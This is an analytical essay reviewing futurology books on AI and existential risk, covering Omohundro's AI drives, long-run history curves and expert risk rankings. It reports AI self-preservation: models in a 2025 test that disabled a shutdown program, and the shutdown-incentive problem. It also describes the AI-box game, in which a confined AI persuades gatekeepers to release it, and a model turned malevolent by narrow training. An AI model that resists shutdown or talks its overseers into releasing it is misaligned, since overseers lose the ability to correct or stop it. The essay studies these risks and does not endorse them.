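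### Self-preservation and the off switch

Batin and Turchin list three common misconceptions about AI safety: that people could switch the machine off, that AI is harmless without a network connection, and that any sufficiently advanced mind will be kind.

Their answer to the first relies on the American computer scientist Steve Omohundro. *The basic AI drives* (Omohundro, 2008) describes "drives" that he expected in "sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design" as by-products of having a goal at all. They include self-improvement, self-preservation, acquiring resources and resisting changes to the goal. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) illustrates the argument about self-preservation with a chess robot. A robot whose goal is to play good chess should try to stay on, because it cannot play when it is turned off.

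According to Self-Aware Systems' *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), published on Omohundro's website, a system could also protect itself by making copies and spreading them over a wide area, which would make it harder to stop. The chess robot would benefit from more computing power, and from money to buy chess books and hire tutors. The same reasoning about resources applies to a machine that calculates pi.

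*The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (Responsible Intelligent Systems, 2018), a blog post from a project at Utrecht University, rejects Omohundro's argument as misguided. According to the post, he claims that AI of the kind we already have would threaten anything that stands in the way of a narrow goal. But Omohundro wrote about sufficiently advanced systems, and he called the drives tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". A chess program on a phone is not a counterexample, because it has no information about its off switch.

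Batin and Turchin go further than Omohundro by suggesting that self-preservation may displace the machine's original goals. Omohundro's argument does not support this. The chess robot protects itself for the sake of chess, so it should let itself be destroyed if that would secure more good chess, for instance once better copies were running. Self-preservation that serves a goal cannot replace it in a machine that reasons consistently. But a machine that learns its behaviour from rewards might come to value survival for its own sake, because survival so often accompanied reward. Similarly, natural selection favoured the fear of death because it helped our ancestors leave children, yet people who never want children fear death too. The suggestion is therefore plausible for trained systems, though Batin and Turchin needed a different argument for it.

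Engineers could try to remove the problem by giving the machine a suitable reward for being shut down. Burden and colleagues summarise work by Nate Soares and others on why this is difficult. If the reward is too small, the machine has reason to resist, and if it is too large, the machine has reason to provoke its overseers into pressing the button. Making shutdown worth exactly as much as continuing gives the machine a reason to take risks. Suppose a safe plan and a shutdown are each worth 50 points. A gamble with equal chances of yielding 100 points or nothing is worth 50 on average, so the machine would not prefer it to the safe plan. But if the machine can get itself shut down whenever the gamble fails, the gamble yields either 100 or 50, an average of 75.

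In 2025 Palisade Research also tested the argument about self-preservation. The researchers gave AI models a series of simple mathematical problems and warned them partway through that the computer would soon shut down. Several models sometimes disabled the shutdown program and kept working, some even when explicitly told to allow the shutdown. The wording of the instructions changed the results considerably, which is hard to reconcile with a firm wish to survive. Training that rewards finished tasks is enough to explain the behaviour, because the shutdown was an obstacle to finishing. That is still close to Omohundro's argument, in which a machine avoids a shutdown only because it would interrupt the work.

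The researchers were in no danger, since they could have cut the power at any moment. Batin and Turchin's conclusion that nobody could switch off a hostile AI holds only if the AI also foresees the attempt and has either copies elsewhere or people willing to defend it.

### The AI-box experiment

One proposal for containing a powerful AI that might resist a shutdown is to keep it on an isolated computer, where it could only exchange text with its makers. Batin and Turchin reply that it would persuade its makers to release it. They support this with Yudkowsky's AI-box experiment, a game in which one person plays a confined AI and another plays the gatekeeper who decides whether to release it. The gatekeeper released the AI in three of five games.

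Yudkowsky devised the game in 2002 to answer people who said that no argument could persuade them. He played the AI himself, by text, for at least two hours. He offered Nathan Russell $10 if Russell kept the AI confined, and a few months later offered David McFadzean $20 on the same terms. Both let the AI out. His rules forbade the AI player to offer bribes or make threats outside the game, and a gatekeeper tricked into typing the wrong words did not count as persuaded. Gatekeepers could refuse for any reason or none, as long as they kept talking. Neither player could reveal what they had said.

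Yudkowsky described the other three games in *Shut up and do the impossible!* (2008). People had begun to offer him thousands of dollars if he could persuade them. He won the first, lost the next two and then stopped, because he disliked the person he became when he started to lose. His only hint about his method was that there was no clever trick and he "just did it the hard way".

Batin and Turchin treat the three releases as proof. A single release is enough to disprove the claim that nobody would ever let the AI out. The releases are also some evidence that boxing is unreliable in general, since a superhuman AI could presumably persuade people better than Yudkowsky can. But five games are too few to show how often gatekeepers give in. A standard statistical calculation puts the true rate for such players anywhere between about 15 and 95 per cent. The players were also not a random sample.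 Yudkowsky preferred opponents who recommended boxing and could not imagine being persuaded, although he thought those who put up large sums were mostly curious. He called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence", and the secrecy rule prevents anyone from checking whether the winning arguments would work on other people.

Later games by other players had mixed results. The gatekeeper lost in *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, while the AI player lost in *I played as AI in AI box and it was generally frustrating*. The gatekeeper in the second game found it uninteresting, and one commenter there suggested answering every offer with the same refusal, though this would mean being bored for two hours.

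The game also differs from a real laboratory in ways that help the AI player. A gatekeeper in the game loses only a few dollars by giving in and knows that no real AI will escape. He must decide alone, without taking a night to think or consulting colleagues. A laboratory could require five people to agree. If each independently had a 60 per cent chance of giving in, all five would do so about 8 per cent of the time. A far more persuasive AI, with a 99 per cent chance of persuading each person, would still succeed 95 per cent of the time. Other rules make the game harder for the AI player than real life would be. A real AI could offer real money, or hide a means of escape in a useful blueprint.

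Since *Futurology* was published, the companies that build AI have mostly not tried to confine it. OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public in November 2022 and began connecting it to the internet within months because customers found it more useful that way. Batin and Turchin worried about how an AI might persuade its makers to release it from confinement, but commercial competition gave companies a reason to do so with little persuasion.

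### Kind minds and ideal states

The belief that any highly advanced mind will be kind is the most philosophical of the three misconceptions. If intelligence is the ability to steer the future towards a goal, more intelligence makes a mind better at reaching its goal but does not determine what the goal is. Bostrom called this independence of intelligence and goals the orthogonality thesis, and he and Muehlhauser defended it in their 2014 essay. Knowing what is good does not make a mind want to do it, as clever criminals show, so the thesis can hold even if a sufficiently intelligent mind would discover objective moral truths.

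In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported that a capable language model, after further training on computer code with hidden security flaws, answered a selected set of unrelated questions malevolently about a fifth of the time. It sometimes recommended that AI should enslave people. The extra training was narrow and did not make the model a more powerful reasoner. Its earlier good behaviour had evidently come from its training, and a small amount of different training could undo it.

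The AI that Batin and Turchin would like resembles an ideal state, a just and capable government that looks after everyone. They list what it should do for people but give no method for building it. They also leave out the devices that make real states tolerable, such as elections, courts and limits on office, which people invented because they could not rely on finding good rulers.

Even agreeing on the wishes would be difficult. Three equal groups might have to choose between more security, more freedom and more wealth. The first prefers them in that order. The second ranks freedom first, then wealth, then security, and the third ranks wealth first, then security, then freedom. Two of the three groups then prefer security to freedom, two prefer freedom to wealth, and two prefer wealth to security, so whatever the AI chooses, a majority would prefer another option. An ideal state needs a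 way to settle such conflicts, which a list of wishes does not provide.

Yudkowsky had attempted this with what he called coherent extrapolated volition. The AI would carry out what people would want if they knew more and thought faster, wherever those improved wishes agreed. As Burden and colleagues point out, he left open how much agreement this would take, and intended the idea more as a philosophy of design than as a plan engineers could follow. It still goes further than a list, because it specifies where the AI should look for the answer.

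Turchin must have known the difference between describing a good AI and having a method for building one, since he had translated the chapter in which Yudkowsky distinguishes choosing a bad goal from failing to program a good one. In *Shut up and do the impossible!* Yudkowsky wrote that building a Friendly AI, a superhuman AI whose goals stay good for people, was impossible, by which he meant that nobody could yet see any way to do it. A reader who came to the subject through *Futurology* would have learned what a good AI should be like, but not how far anyone was from making one. This was a significant omission for a book that hoped to move its readers to act, because finding a method was the work that most needed doing.

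### The forecast and the sixteen projects

Batin and Turchin forecast the development of AI in four stages and list sixteen AI projects in a table. Forecasts by stages work best when a technology's abilities improve together, and AI's have not. The strongest systems of December 2026 often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have solved famous problems in mathematics, but they can still misread a picture that a child would understand. It is hard to say which stage they have reached because they are far beyond human level in some respects and short of it in others.

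More seriously, the table leaves out deep learning, the method behind all the leading systems of 2026. Deep learning trains neural networks with many layers on large numbers of examples. In the autumn of 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton used it to win a contest in recognising objects in photographs. Their program's five best guesses missed the right answer 15 per cent of the time, against 26 per cent for the runner-up. The result came too late for a book published that year, but deep networks were already improving speech recognition, and in 2011 one had beaten people at reading German traffic signs.

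Yudkowsky's comparison of neural-network researchers to alchemists, which Turchin had translated, may help explain the omission. A table of projects was also a poor way to notice a new method, because in 2012 the main users of deep learning were small groups working on speech and images that had no declared plan to build a general AI.

The growth of computing since then would have been hard to predict from earlier trends. Burden and colleagues reproduce estimates that the computation used to train leading systems doubled about every two years until 2010, then about every six months until around 2015, and roughly every ten months after that. Over five years, the pre-2010 rate increases computation about sixfold and the latest rate about 65-fold.

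Deep learning also changes the safety argument. Batin and Turchin's pi machine has a goal that its makers wrote down, whereas the makers of a modern language model train it to predict the next word in a vast body of text, then adjust it by rewarding answers that people or other programs prefer. The model learns a great deal about what people mean, so an accident like the pi machine, which takes its goal literally, is less likely. But the language model's makers cannot read its goals in its code, so they have to infer them largely from its behaviour.

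## Two books on long-run history: Nazaretyan (2013) and the Grinins (2015)

Batin and Turchin based their forecasts on what particular technologies might do. Nazaretyan and the Grinins worked in universal history, which studies cosmic, biological and human history as one process, and their books start from the distant past rather than from a list of dangers.

The psychologist Akop Nazaretyan (1948–2019) published *Нелинейное будущее* ("Nonlinear Future") in 2013 with Russia 2045, a movement that the businessman Dmitry Itskov had founded to move human minds into artificial bodies by 2045. Nazaretyan revised the book in 2014 and again for the third edition of January 2015, which has 512 pages and a glossary of more than 800 terms. In 2015, the historian Leonid Grinin and the biologist Anton Grinin published their history of technology from stone tools to nanorobots.

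### A law of shrinking intervals

Nazaretyan's forecast depends on a calculation by Alexander Panov, a physicist at Moscow State University. Panov listed twenty great transitions, beginning with the origin of life and ending with the collapse of the Soviet bloc in 1991. He found that the date *t*ₙ of the *n*th transition after the origin of life roughly follows

*t*ₙ = *t*\* − *T*/αⁿ

Here *T* is about four billion years, the age of life on Earth, and *t*\* is the date at which the series runs out. The factor α is about 2.67, so each transition leaves 2.67 times less time before *t*\* than the one before it. Panov's fit put *t*\* at about 2004, give or take 15 years. With these figures the formula gives the following terms:

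| *n* | Years before 2004, by the formula | Transition on Panov's list | Its date, in years before 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 billion | oxygen crisis among early life | 1.5 billion |
| 4 | 79 million | end of the dinosaurs | 66 million |
| 7 | 4.1 million | early stone tools | 1.8 million |
| 12 | 30,000 | farming | 10,000 |
| 15 | 1,600 | start of the Middle Ages | 1,500 |
| 16 | 600 | start of the modern era | 500 |
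| 18 | 84 | computers | 54 |

The match is good for a formula with three constants, but farming is late by a factor of three, which is more than one step of the series. A smaller *T* would improve the fit for the middle terms but worsen it for the early ones. An error of that size is hard to see on a chart that runs from decades to billions of years.

The formula implies infinitely many transitions before *t*\*. No society can go through a revolution every day and then every second, so the law must fail by *t*\* at the latest. *t*\* is a singularity in the mathematical sense, whereas Turchin and Batin use the word for a point beyond which nobody can foresee technological change.

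In Nazaretyan's summary of the book, the speed of global change approaches infinity around the middle of the twenty-first century, and the gap between transitions shrinks to zero. He takes this as a sign that an exceptionally sharp turn is coming. In a later article, *Mega-History and the 21st century singularity puzzle*, he calls the turn a "polyfurcation", a fork with more than two branches, and notes that Australian, Russian and American researchers had made such calculations independently. The Australian is the economic historian Graeme Snooks, and the American is Kurzweil.

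### How the choice of events shapes the curve

The American biologist P. Z. Myers objected to Kurzweil's chart because people know the recent past in more detail than the remote past. Someone listing the great events of all time may therefore pick a few from the last century, a few from the last thousand years and a few from the last million. Such a list will seem to accelerate towards the compiler's own time, even if nothing in the world has sped up.

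Small changes to Panov's list show how much the acceleration depends on which events are chosen. His intervals after the start of the modern era are 335 years (1500 to 1835), 115 years (1835 to 1950) and 41 years (1950 to 1991). If the outbreak of the First World War in 1914 is added, the intervals become 335, 79, 36 and 41 years, and the acceleration stops. Panov's list also jumps from the burst of animal life about 570 million years ago to the age of reptiles about 235 million years ago. It leaves out the spread of plants and animals onto land, which many biologists would count among the greatest transitions. Adding that event at 400 million years ago splits the long interval into two nearly equal ones.

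Kurzweil answered the objection by pooling fifteen lists from sources including *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the American Museum of Natural History. Pooling removes the quirks of any one compiler, but all the compilers lived in the same period and learned much the same history. For the same reason, the agreement among Snooks, Panov and Kurzweil is weak evidence.

Estimates of the date differ. Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, fitted a simple curve to both series and obtained a singular date of 2027 for Panov's events and 2029 for Kurzweil's. Panov's own fit had given 2004, and Nazaretyan's middle of the century is some twenty years later than Korotayev's dates. If the date is 2027, the formula puts the transitions after 1991 in about 2013, 2022, 2025 and the spring of 2026. A believer could match the first to the rise of deep learning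 and the second to either ChatGPT or Russia's invasion of Ukraine, so the formula predicts very little about what will happen.

Andrey Korotayev, a Moscow scholar of long-run social change, accepts that the pattern is real but, unlike Kurzweil, thinks the singular date marks an inflection point, after which global development will slow. World population is a good precedent. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues showed in the journal *Science* that a curve of the same type had fitted population for nearly two thousand years, and that it reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. The growth rate peaked in the late 1960s and has fallen by more than half since. In 2026 the world had about 8.3 billion people. The curve stopped fitting half a century before its end date, without a catastrophe.

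### Weapons and self-restraint

Nazaretyan's second main idea does not depend on the curve. He called it the hypothesis of techno-humanitarian balance: the more powerful a society's weapons and tools, the better its means of restraining itself must be if it is to survive. He expressed the relation as a ratio,

internal stability = *f*(*R*) / *g*(*T*)

where *R* is the quality of cultural restraint, *T* is technological power, and *f* and *g* both rise with their arguments. Technology also protects a society against outside shocks such as drought or invasion. A well-armed society with weak restraint is therefore safer from its neighbours and from nature but more likely to destroy itself.

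Nazaretyan's evidence starts with the first stone tools. The Austrian zoologist Konrad Lorenz had argued that animals with dangerous natural weapons, such as wolves, inherit strong inhibitions against killing their own kind, while weakly armed animals, such as doves, do not need them. Nazaretyan describes the early human as a "dove with a hawk's beak", an animal that acquired a deadly weapon without the inhibition to match. He suggests that an irrational fear of the dead restrained early humans instead, since people who expected a victim to come back for revenge would hesitate to kill.

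He explains the moral teachings of the first millennium BC in a similar way. Bronze weapons were expensive, so armies were small. Iron was much cheaper, so rulers could arm most of their men. Assyrian kings of the ninth century BC boasted in inscriptions of the numbers they had slaughtered. Over the following centuries Confucius, the Buddha, the Hebrew prophets and the Greek philosophers taught people to judge their own conduct, which Nazaretyan regards as a response to iron weapons.

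The order of events fits, but many other things changed in the same centuries, including trade, coinage and the spread of writing. China fits less well, because Confucius lived when Chinese armies still fought mainly with bronze.

Nazaretyan's example of failure is a hunting people in the highlands of Indochina who obtained American carbines during the Vietnam War. By his account, they soon wiped out their game and shot one another, and the survivors left the mountains. The case closely matches his hypothesis, but wartime bombing and displacement could have broken up their society even without the carbines.

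Nazaretyan's broadest evidence is what he calls the bloodshed ratio, the number of killings in a period divided by the population. A village of 150 people that loses one person every two years to violence has a rate of about 330 per 100,000 a year. If 150 million people died in the wars and political killings of the twentieth century, a middling estimate, the world's rate was about 50 per 100,000 a year. The village is roughly seven times as violent, despite its simpler weapons. Nazaretyan concludes that the ratio has fallen unevenly over thousands of years while weapons have become far more destructive, so restraint must have grown.

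Restraint is not the only possible explanation. Dean Falk and Charles Hildebolt found in 2017 that the share of people killed in war falls as a population grows, in both small societies and states, because larger populations send a smaller proportion of their members to fight. Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Taleb argued in 2016 that the historical record is too short to reveal a decline in war. Deaths in war follow a power law, like the disasters that Malinetsky's school studied, so the deaths in one future war could outweigh a century of peace.

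The hypothesis also risks being circular, because a society's restraint can be judged sufficient or insufficient by whether the society survives a new weapon. Testing the idea would require measuring restraint before the outcome is known, and the bloodshed ratio cannot do that because it measures the outcome itself.

Even if Nazaretyan is right about the past, his account of it offers limited comfort about the future. If a society has a 70 per cent chance of adapting to each new weapon, only about 3 per cent of societies will survive ten such weapons. The survivors' history will be an unbroken run of successes, but their chance of surviving an eleventh weapon will still be 70 per cent. In the past, neighbours could take over the land of a society that failed. Nuclear weapons and engineered diseases threaten every society at once, so there may be no neighbours left to do so.

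### Extinction and machine minds in *Nonlinear Future*

Nazaretyan discusses the end of humanity and describes three broad outcomes for the century: a collapse, a change in the direction of development, and a breakthrough to something qualitatively new. In the best case, mind, which already shapes the planet, could one day shape the cosmos as well. He thinks the decisive obstacle may be the "suicidal unreadiness" of mind to cope with the power of its own tools, rather than physical law.

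One section concerns "knowledge of mass destruction", a phrase that goes back to a 2000 essay by the American computer scientist Bill Joy. It refers to weapons whose scarce ingredient is information, which is very easy to copy. Another section is about human biology. Medicine now saves many children who would once have died, so harmful mutations accumulate. This would take many generations to matter, and people might by then be able to correct the mutations, so it is a much smaller danger for this century than knowledge of mass destruction.

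Unlike Turchin, Nazaretyan focuses mainly on motives. Groups have long held together by uniting against a common enemy, and this helped them survive. He uses the term "delayed dysfunction" for cases where a habit that once served a system comes to endanger it. He therefore sees religions and ideologies that need an enemy as a danger in a world with modern weapons, and he looks to universal history for a sense of purpose that all people could share. He does not make clear how a view of the past familiar mostly to academics could replace faiths with billions of followers before mid-century.

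He also applies the hypothesis to other planets. If every civilisation needs enough restraint to match the power of its technology, most may fail this "test of maturity", which would explain why we see no sign of them. Hanson's Great Filter would then lie ahead of us, though we cannot tell where it lies from the lack of signs alone.

Nazaretyan's book gives surprisingly little space to machine intelligence, given that it was issued with Russia 2045. None of its chapter or section headings mentions artificial intelligence. The book treats intelligence as one of six long trends, along with technology, population, social organisation, the limiting of violence and a growing reliance on the virtual. This follows from the theory, which is about how creatures that kill one another learn to stop. The societies in Nazaretyan's examples learned because their own members suffered from the violence,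 and an AI of the kind Yudkowsky described would have no such history. If it is treated as a tool, it adds to *T*, and people must restrain their use of it. If it acts for itself, the ratio would need a separate *R* for the machine, and the record of iron swords and carbines would not help in estimating it.

### The Grinins and self-managing systems

*От рубил до нанороботов* ("From Hand Axes to Nanorobots") covers the same span of human history with a different theory. Razin (2016) describes it in detail in *Технологии XXI века. Наши надежды и опасения* ("Technologies of the 21st century: our hopes and fears"). The Grinins divide history into four "principles of production": hunting and gathering, farming and crafts, industry and trade, and the present scientific-cybernetic one. Each of the last three begins with a production revolution, which has three phases. New techniques appear in the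 first and spread in the second, and further invention in the third gives the new system its mature form.

Grinin and Grinin (2015), in *The Cybernetic Revolution and Historical Process*, presented the theory in English, with a forecast for the next half-century. They date the start of the cybernetic revolution to the 1950s and expect its final phase to begin in the 2030s and end in the 2060s or 2070s. They get these dates by comparing the phases of earlier revolutions, which they think follow the same pattern. But there have been only two earlier production revolutions, the agrarian and the industrial, which is enough to suggest a pattern but not to show how far a third revolution may depart from it.

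The Grinins' history also shows why smooth curves of acceleration can mislead. A larger population has more inventors, which is one common explanation for acceleration. The Grinins point out that China's population reached 400 million, whereas in the early seventeenth century England had only about 5 million people and the Netherlands about 3 million. The machine revolution nevertheless happened in England. They argue that fertile land in Asia supported rapid population growth and so preserved the old methods.

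The Grinins expect the final phase to bring what they call self-managing systems, which need little human intervention. They expect it to start in medicine, with artificial organs, tiny robots that destroy diseased cells in the bloodstream, and remote diagnosis. A linked group of technologies will follow, which they call MANBRIC: medical, additive (3D printing), nano, bio, robotic, information and cognitive. Artificial intelligence falls under cognitive. By 2026 the order looked doubtful, since AI was advancing much faster than artificial organs. But the Grinins foresaw that programming would become simpler and that people would talk to machines in ordinary language, which AI models have made routine.

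The Grinins name social and moral dangers. Longer lives could lead to conflict between generations or to rule by the old, and the very old might resemble Jonathan Swift's immortals, who remember only their past and can do nothing in the present. Batin and Turchin treat the defeat of ageing as the good half of the dilemma, while the Grinins describe how it could go badly without anyone dying early. "Smart" devices might begin to decide what is best for their owners. As brain research explains more behaviour by physiology, people may stop holding anyone responsible for evil acts. People overwhelmed by information may leave decisions to systems that calculate the best option, so that calculation replaces moral choice. The Grinins also expect self-managing systems to monitor and control individuals.

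None of these would be a global catastrophe in Turchin and Batin's sense. The Grinins also reject the hope that inspired Russia 2045. They argue that the brain's main function is to exchange signals with the body, and that the idea of transplanting consciousness is therefore a "crude and ignorant fantasy". This conclusion is hasty, because an artificial body could in principle also send the brain signals, but their argument does show why a brain without any body would not work.

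Neither book seems to have been written in answer to Turchin, Bostrom or Yudkowsky. Nazaretyan's headings name Snooks, Panov and the physicist Enrico Fermi, and the writers whom Razin connects with the Grinins' argument include Marx and Lem. None of the three risk theorists appears in either place, though one of the long bibliographies may cite them in passing. The arguments show no visible influence from the literature Turchin had translated.

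### Razin's objection

Razin praises the book's division of history and agrees that nobody can turn completely into a cyborg. He mainly objects to its central term, arguing that what the Grinins call self-managing systems are only complicated self-regulating ones. A self-regulating system follows a principle that someone else has chosen, as an autopilot holds a course, while a self-managing system makes strategic decisions. When its old principles stop working together, a self-managing system must choose a new form of organisation and set itself new goals. Razin calls such a moment a bifurcation point, a term Moiseev had applied to the climate.

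His example of a truly self-managing system is a machine that has decided to start a war against people. In his view nobody needs such a machine, so he proposes a moral limit on the cybernetic revolution, under which engineers should ensure that no machine can leave the programme of self-regulation that people have set for it. He thinks combat robots have already brought us close to this limit.

Razin's distinction is clearer than the Grinins' own, which rests on how much information a system handles. As a safety rule, however, it does not cover the case that worried Bostrom and Yudkowsky. Batin and Turchin's machine that calculates pi consumes the world by following its programme, without ever choosing a new goal. Razin's rule would stop a machine that disobeys its instructions, but engineers would also need a way to tell whether the instructions are safe.

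He also asks what will determine the value of goods once machines do the work. Marx traced value to human labour, so a factory without workers poses a problem for his theory and, Razin suggests, for capitalism. The Grinins explain how earlier revolutions changed social relations, but they say little about the present one beyond calling for greater responsibility.

Razin's review appeared in the almanac *Evolution*, which is close to the Grinins. *Once More about Aspects, Directions, General Patterns and Principles of Evolutionary Development* (Grinin and Korotayev 2015) introduced an English volume also called *Evolution*, which Grinin and Korotayev edited for Uchitel, the publisher of the Grinins' book. This closeness gives Razin's objections more weight and his praise less. Nazaretyan's reviewers were also close to him. The third edition of his book lists four, including Korotayev and Panov,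 and the book relies on Panov's calculation.

### The successor of 2024

Korotayev joined the Grinins to write *Cybernetic Revolution and Global Aging* (Springer, 2024), which extends the forecast to the next hundred years and combines it with the ageing of the world's population. In *Review of 'Cybernetic Revolution and Global Aging'* (2025), Jack Goldstone, an American sociologist known for his work on revolutions, praises the authors' courage in looking a century ahead and considers the attempt essential to gaining control over the future. Goldstone had edited a handbook with Grinin and Korotayev two years before the book came out, and his review appeared in a journal that they help to run.

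He reports that the Grinins expect an older society, more stable and less prone to conflict, but also more regulated. He questions whether people will accept this or insist on more freedom and unpredictability. He worries that only the rich may be able to afford much longer lives, and that a few investors may take the profits from machines that replace workers. He doesn't test the method behind the dates.

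Goldstone comes closest to discussing extinction when he asks whether the new technology should improve human lives or replace humanity with something post-human. He notices that the heroes of *Star Trek* and *Star Wars* travel between the stars but have the same bodies and brains as we do, and infers that their societies must have decided that altering human beings would be a grave error. This future reassures Goldstone, but it is close to a kind of existential disaster that Bostrom called a crunch, in which humanity permanently fails to outgrow its present limits.

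## How the books ranked AI against nuclear, biological and physics risks

Nazaretyan and the Grinins did not set out to rank dangers, so their priorities show mainly in which hazards they discuss and at what length. Turchin did compare dangers, and his title *War and 25 Other Scenarios of the End of the World* puts war first, though the publisher, which produced political books, may have had its own reasons for preferring that order. The book's 320 pages average about twelve per scenario. In *Structure of the Global Catastrophe*, Turchin also asked how causes combine. If a war could make a pandemic deadlier, there is less reason to rank either above the other.

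The three later books differ more sharply. A dash in the table marks a hazard with no distinct part in a book's main argument.

| Hazard | *Futurology* (2012) | *Nonlinear Future* (2013) | *From Hand Axes to Nanorobots* (2015) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | Own chapter of 28 pages, and again among the global risks; a forecast in four stages | No chapter or section heading | One of seven linked technologies, under "cognitive"; a threat to moral choice |
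| Nuclear war | Part of the risk chapter; most people survive | A case of weapons outgrowing self-restraint | – |
| Engineered disease | Part of the risk chapter; the most serious risk | Falls under "knowledge of mass destruction" | Biotechnology appears as medicine |
| Nanotechnology | Part of the risk chapter | Falls under "knowledge of mass destruction" | Tiny robots appear as medicine |
| Physics experiments | Fall under unintended consequences | – | – |
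| Natural disasters | One supervolcanic eruption per 100,000 years, one ten-kilometre asteroid per 30 million years | Outside shocks that technology helps people withstand | – |

Batin and Turchin give AI nearly 11 per cent of the 263 pages of *Futurology* and cover the other hazards together in the ninth chapter. Only part of that space covers AI as a danger, because the AI chapter also argues that AI is possible and lists the projects trying to build it.

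Probabilities are scarcer than pages. Batin and Turchin give rates only for volcanoes and asteroids, while Nazaretyan and the Grinins forecast dates instead.

### The main question and the most serious risk

In the introduction to *Futurology*, Batin and Turchin call self-improving AI the main question of the whole field, but in the chapter on global risks they call biotechnology the most "mature" and most serious risk.

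The word "mature" suggests that they were thinking about timing. In 2012 Dutch virologists published an experiment in which they altered a bird flu virus so that it could spread between ferrets through the air. Nobody could then build an AI able to redesign itself. A list of risks can reasonably put an existing danger first, even if a later one will matter more.

Suppose that engineered disease carries a 0.1 per cent risk of extinction every year, while AI carries none for 30 years and 0.5 per cent a year after that. Over the next decade, the risk is about 1 per cent from disease and zero from AI. Over a century, it is about 10 per cent from disease and 30 per cent from AI, whose cumulative risk passes that of disease after about 37 years. Both of Batin and Turchin's statements could then be true, but only if each were given with the period it covers. The result depends heavily on the assumption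 that self-improving AI is 30 years away. If it arrived in ten years, its cumulative risk would pass that of disease after about twelve.

The two statements can also be reconciled if the "main question" need not be the largest danger. Yudkowsky called the chapter that Turchin translated "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk" because a superhuman AI with good goals might prevent other disasters. It might also cure ageing, which is the other half of the dilemma in the title of *Futurology*. An engineered virus could do neither. On this reading, AI is the main question because its outcome would settle most of the other questions, wherever it ranks as a threat.

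Neither explanation fully accounts for the words "most serious". Batin and Turchin define a global catastrophe as an event that kills everyone, and it is doubtful that disease ranks first by that standard. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025), a Cambridge scholar's review of the research, reports that infectious disease contributed to only 3.7 per cent of the species extinctions known to have occurred between 1500 and 2008. He cites an estimate that epidemics killed 90 per cent of the indigenous population of the Americas after Europeans arrived, but the other tenth survived. A designed disease could be worse. He describes a "stealth" scenario in which an infection with a long incubation period reaches most of humanity before anyone falls ill. But he thinks extinction is most plausible when one or more diseases combine with other causes.

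Batin and Turchin probably shifted between two meanings of "serious". Biotechnology could be the most likely cause of a disaster that kills millions, and AI the most likely cause of one that kills everyone. A survey from the year of Turchin's first books shows how much the ranking depends on which meaning is used.

### Rankings in English

In July 2008 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom asked participants at an Oxford conference on global catastrophic risks to estimate the chance of various disasters before 2100. For each hazard they asked about a disaster that killed at least a million people, one that killed at least a billion, and extinction. The table gives the median answers beside the estimates that the philosopher Toby Ord published in *The Precipice* in 2020. Ord's figures are for the following hundred years and cover all existential catastrophes, including extinction.

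| Hazard | 2008: a million dead | 2008: a billion dead | 2008: extinction | Ord, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% | no separate figure |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% | 1 in 10 |
| All wars | 98% | 30% | 4% | no separate figure |
| Engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% | 1 in 30 |
| Nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% | 1 in 1,000 |
| Nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% | no separate figure |
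| Natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% | 1 in 10,000 |
| Nuclear terrorism | 15% | 1% | 0.03% | no separate figure |
| Volcanoes, asteroids and exploding stars | not asked | not asked | not asked | 1 in 10,000 |
| All causes | not asked | not asked | 19% | 1 in 6 |

By the median estimates, an engineered pandemic is three times as likely as an AI disaster to kill a million people, but AI is two and a half times as likely to cause extinction. The median for AI is the same for a billion deaths as for extinction, so the participants seem to have thought that a superintelligence able to kill a billion people would probably kill everyone. For nuclear war, the median for extinction is a tenth of the median for a billion deaths, which agrees with Batin and Turchin's view that people would survive a nuclear war.

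The survey is informal evidence. People who attend a conference on catastrophes are more likely than others to think catastrophes probable, and many of them had read the same few authors. Bostrom had put nanotechnology at the top of his list in 2002, and it tied for first in the survey.

By 2020 nanotechnology had lost that place. Ord groups it with dangerous physics experiments among "other" human-made risks, which he puts at 1 in 50 in total. Nuclear war has fallen to 1 in 1,000, and AI alone ranks first. Ord warned that each of his figures could easily be three times too high or too low, so AI might be as low as 1 in 30 and engineered pandemics as high as 1 in 10, which would reverse their order. Nuclear war would rank below both even at the extremes, so that part of his order is firmer.

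Ord made his estimates before chatbots brought AI to the general public, and they are now mainly useful as a record of opinion at that time. ÓhÉigeartaigh, writing five years later, gives fewer numbers of his own. He considers nuclear war unlikely to cause extinction directly, though it would weaken humanity's response to other threats. For natural hazards, he cites an upper limit of 1 in 870,000 a year, or roughly 1 in 8,700 a century, which others derived from how long the genus *Homo* has lasted. He also cites a warning from the American risk researcher Seth Baum that modern civilisation may be fragile in ways earlier humans were not.

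His sources disagree widely about engineered disease. Some judge the chance of extinction "extremely low", while Ord puts the risk at 1 in 30. Part of the gap may come from definitions. ÓhÉigeartaigh treats extinction and existential risk as nearly interchangeable for his purposes, but Ord's figure also counts outcomes in which some people survive without ever recovering.

Of these risks, he links AI most directly to extinction, through the loss of control over a system with superhuman planning ability. He cites a survey of 2,778 AI researchers in which between 37.8 and 51.4 per cent, depending on the question's wording, gave at least a 10 per cent chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. He also notes that many leading researchers think such outcomes highly unlikely. A growing number expect AI as general as human intelligence within decades or even years. On that view, the wait for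 AI, which was the reason biotechnology ranked first in 2012, is now shorter.

He also describes how AI could speed up biology faster than people learn to govern it. This complicates any ranking, because deaths from a lethal virus designed with AI belong under both AI and disease. Counting them only under disease makes AI look safer than it is. The 2008 survey had a similar overlap, since "all wars" includes nuclear wars.

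Physics experiments have the weakest case for a high ranking. They were already among the more exotic risks when the philosopher John Leslie wrote about them in *The end is nigh* (1996). He described an accelerator producing a lump of quark matter that converts everything it touches into more of itself, and a bubble of altered space that expands at nearly the speed of light. He thought the energies needed for the bubble might be two centuries away. The argument that cosmic rays have already done such experiments did not fully convince him, because quark matter made high in the atmosphere might decay before it met enough ordinary matter to grow.

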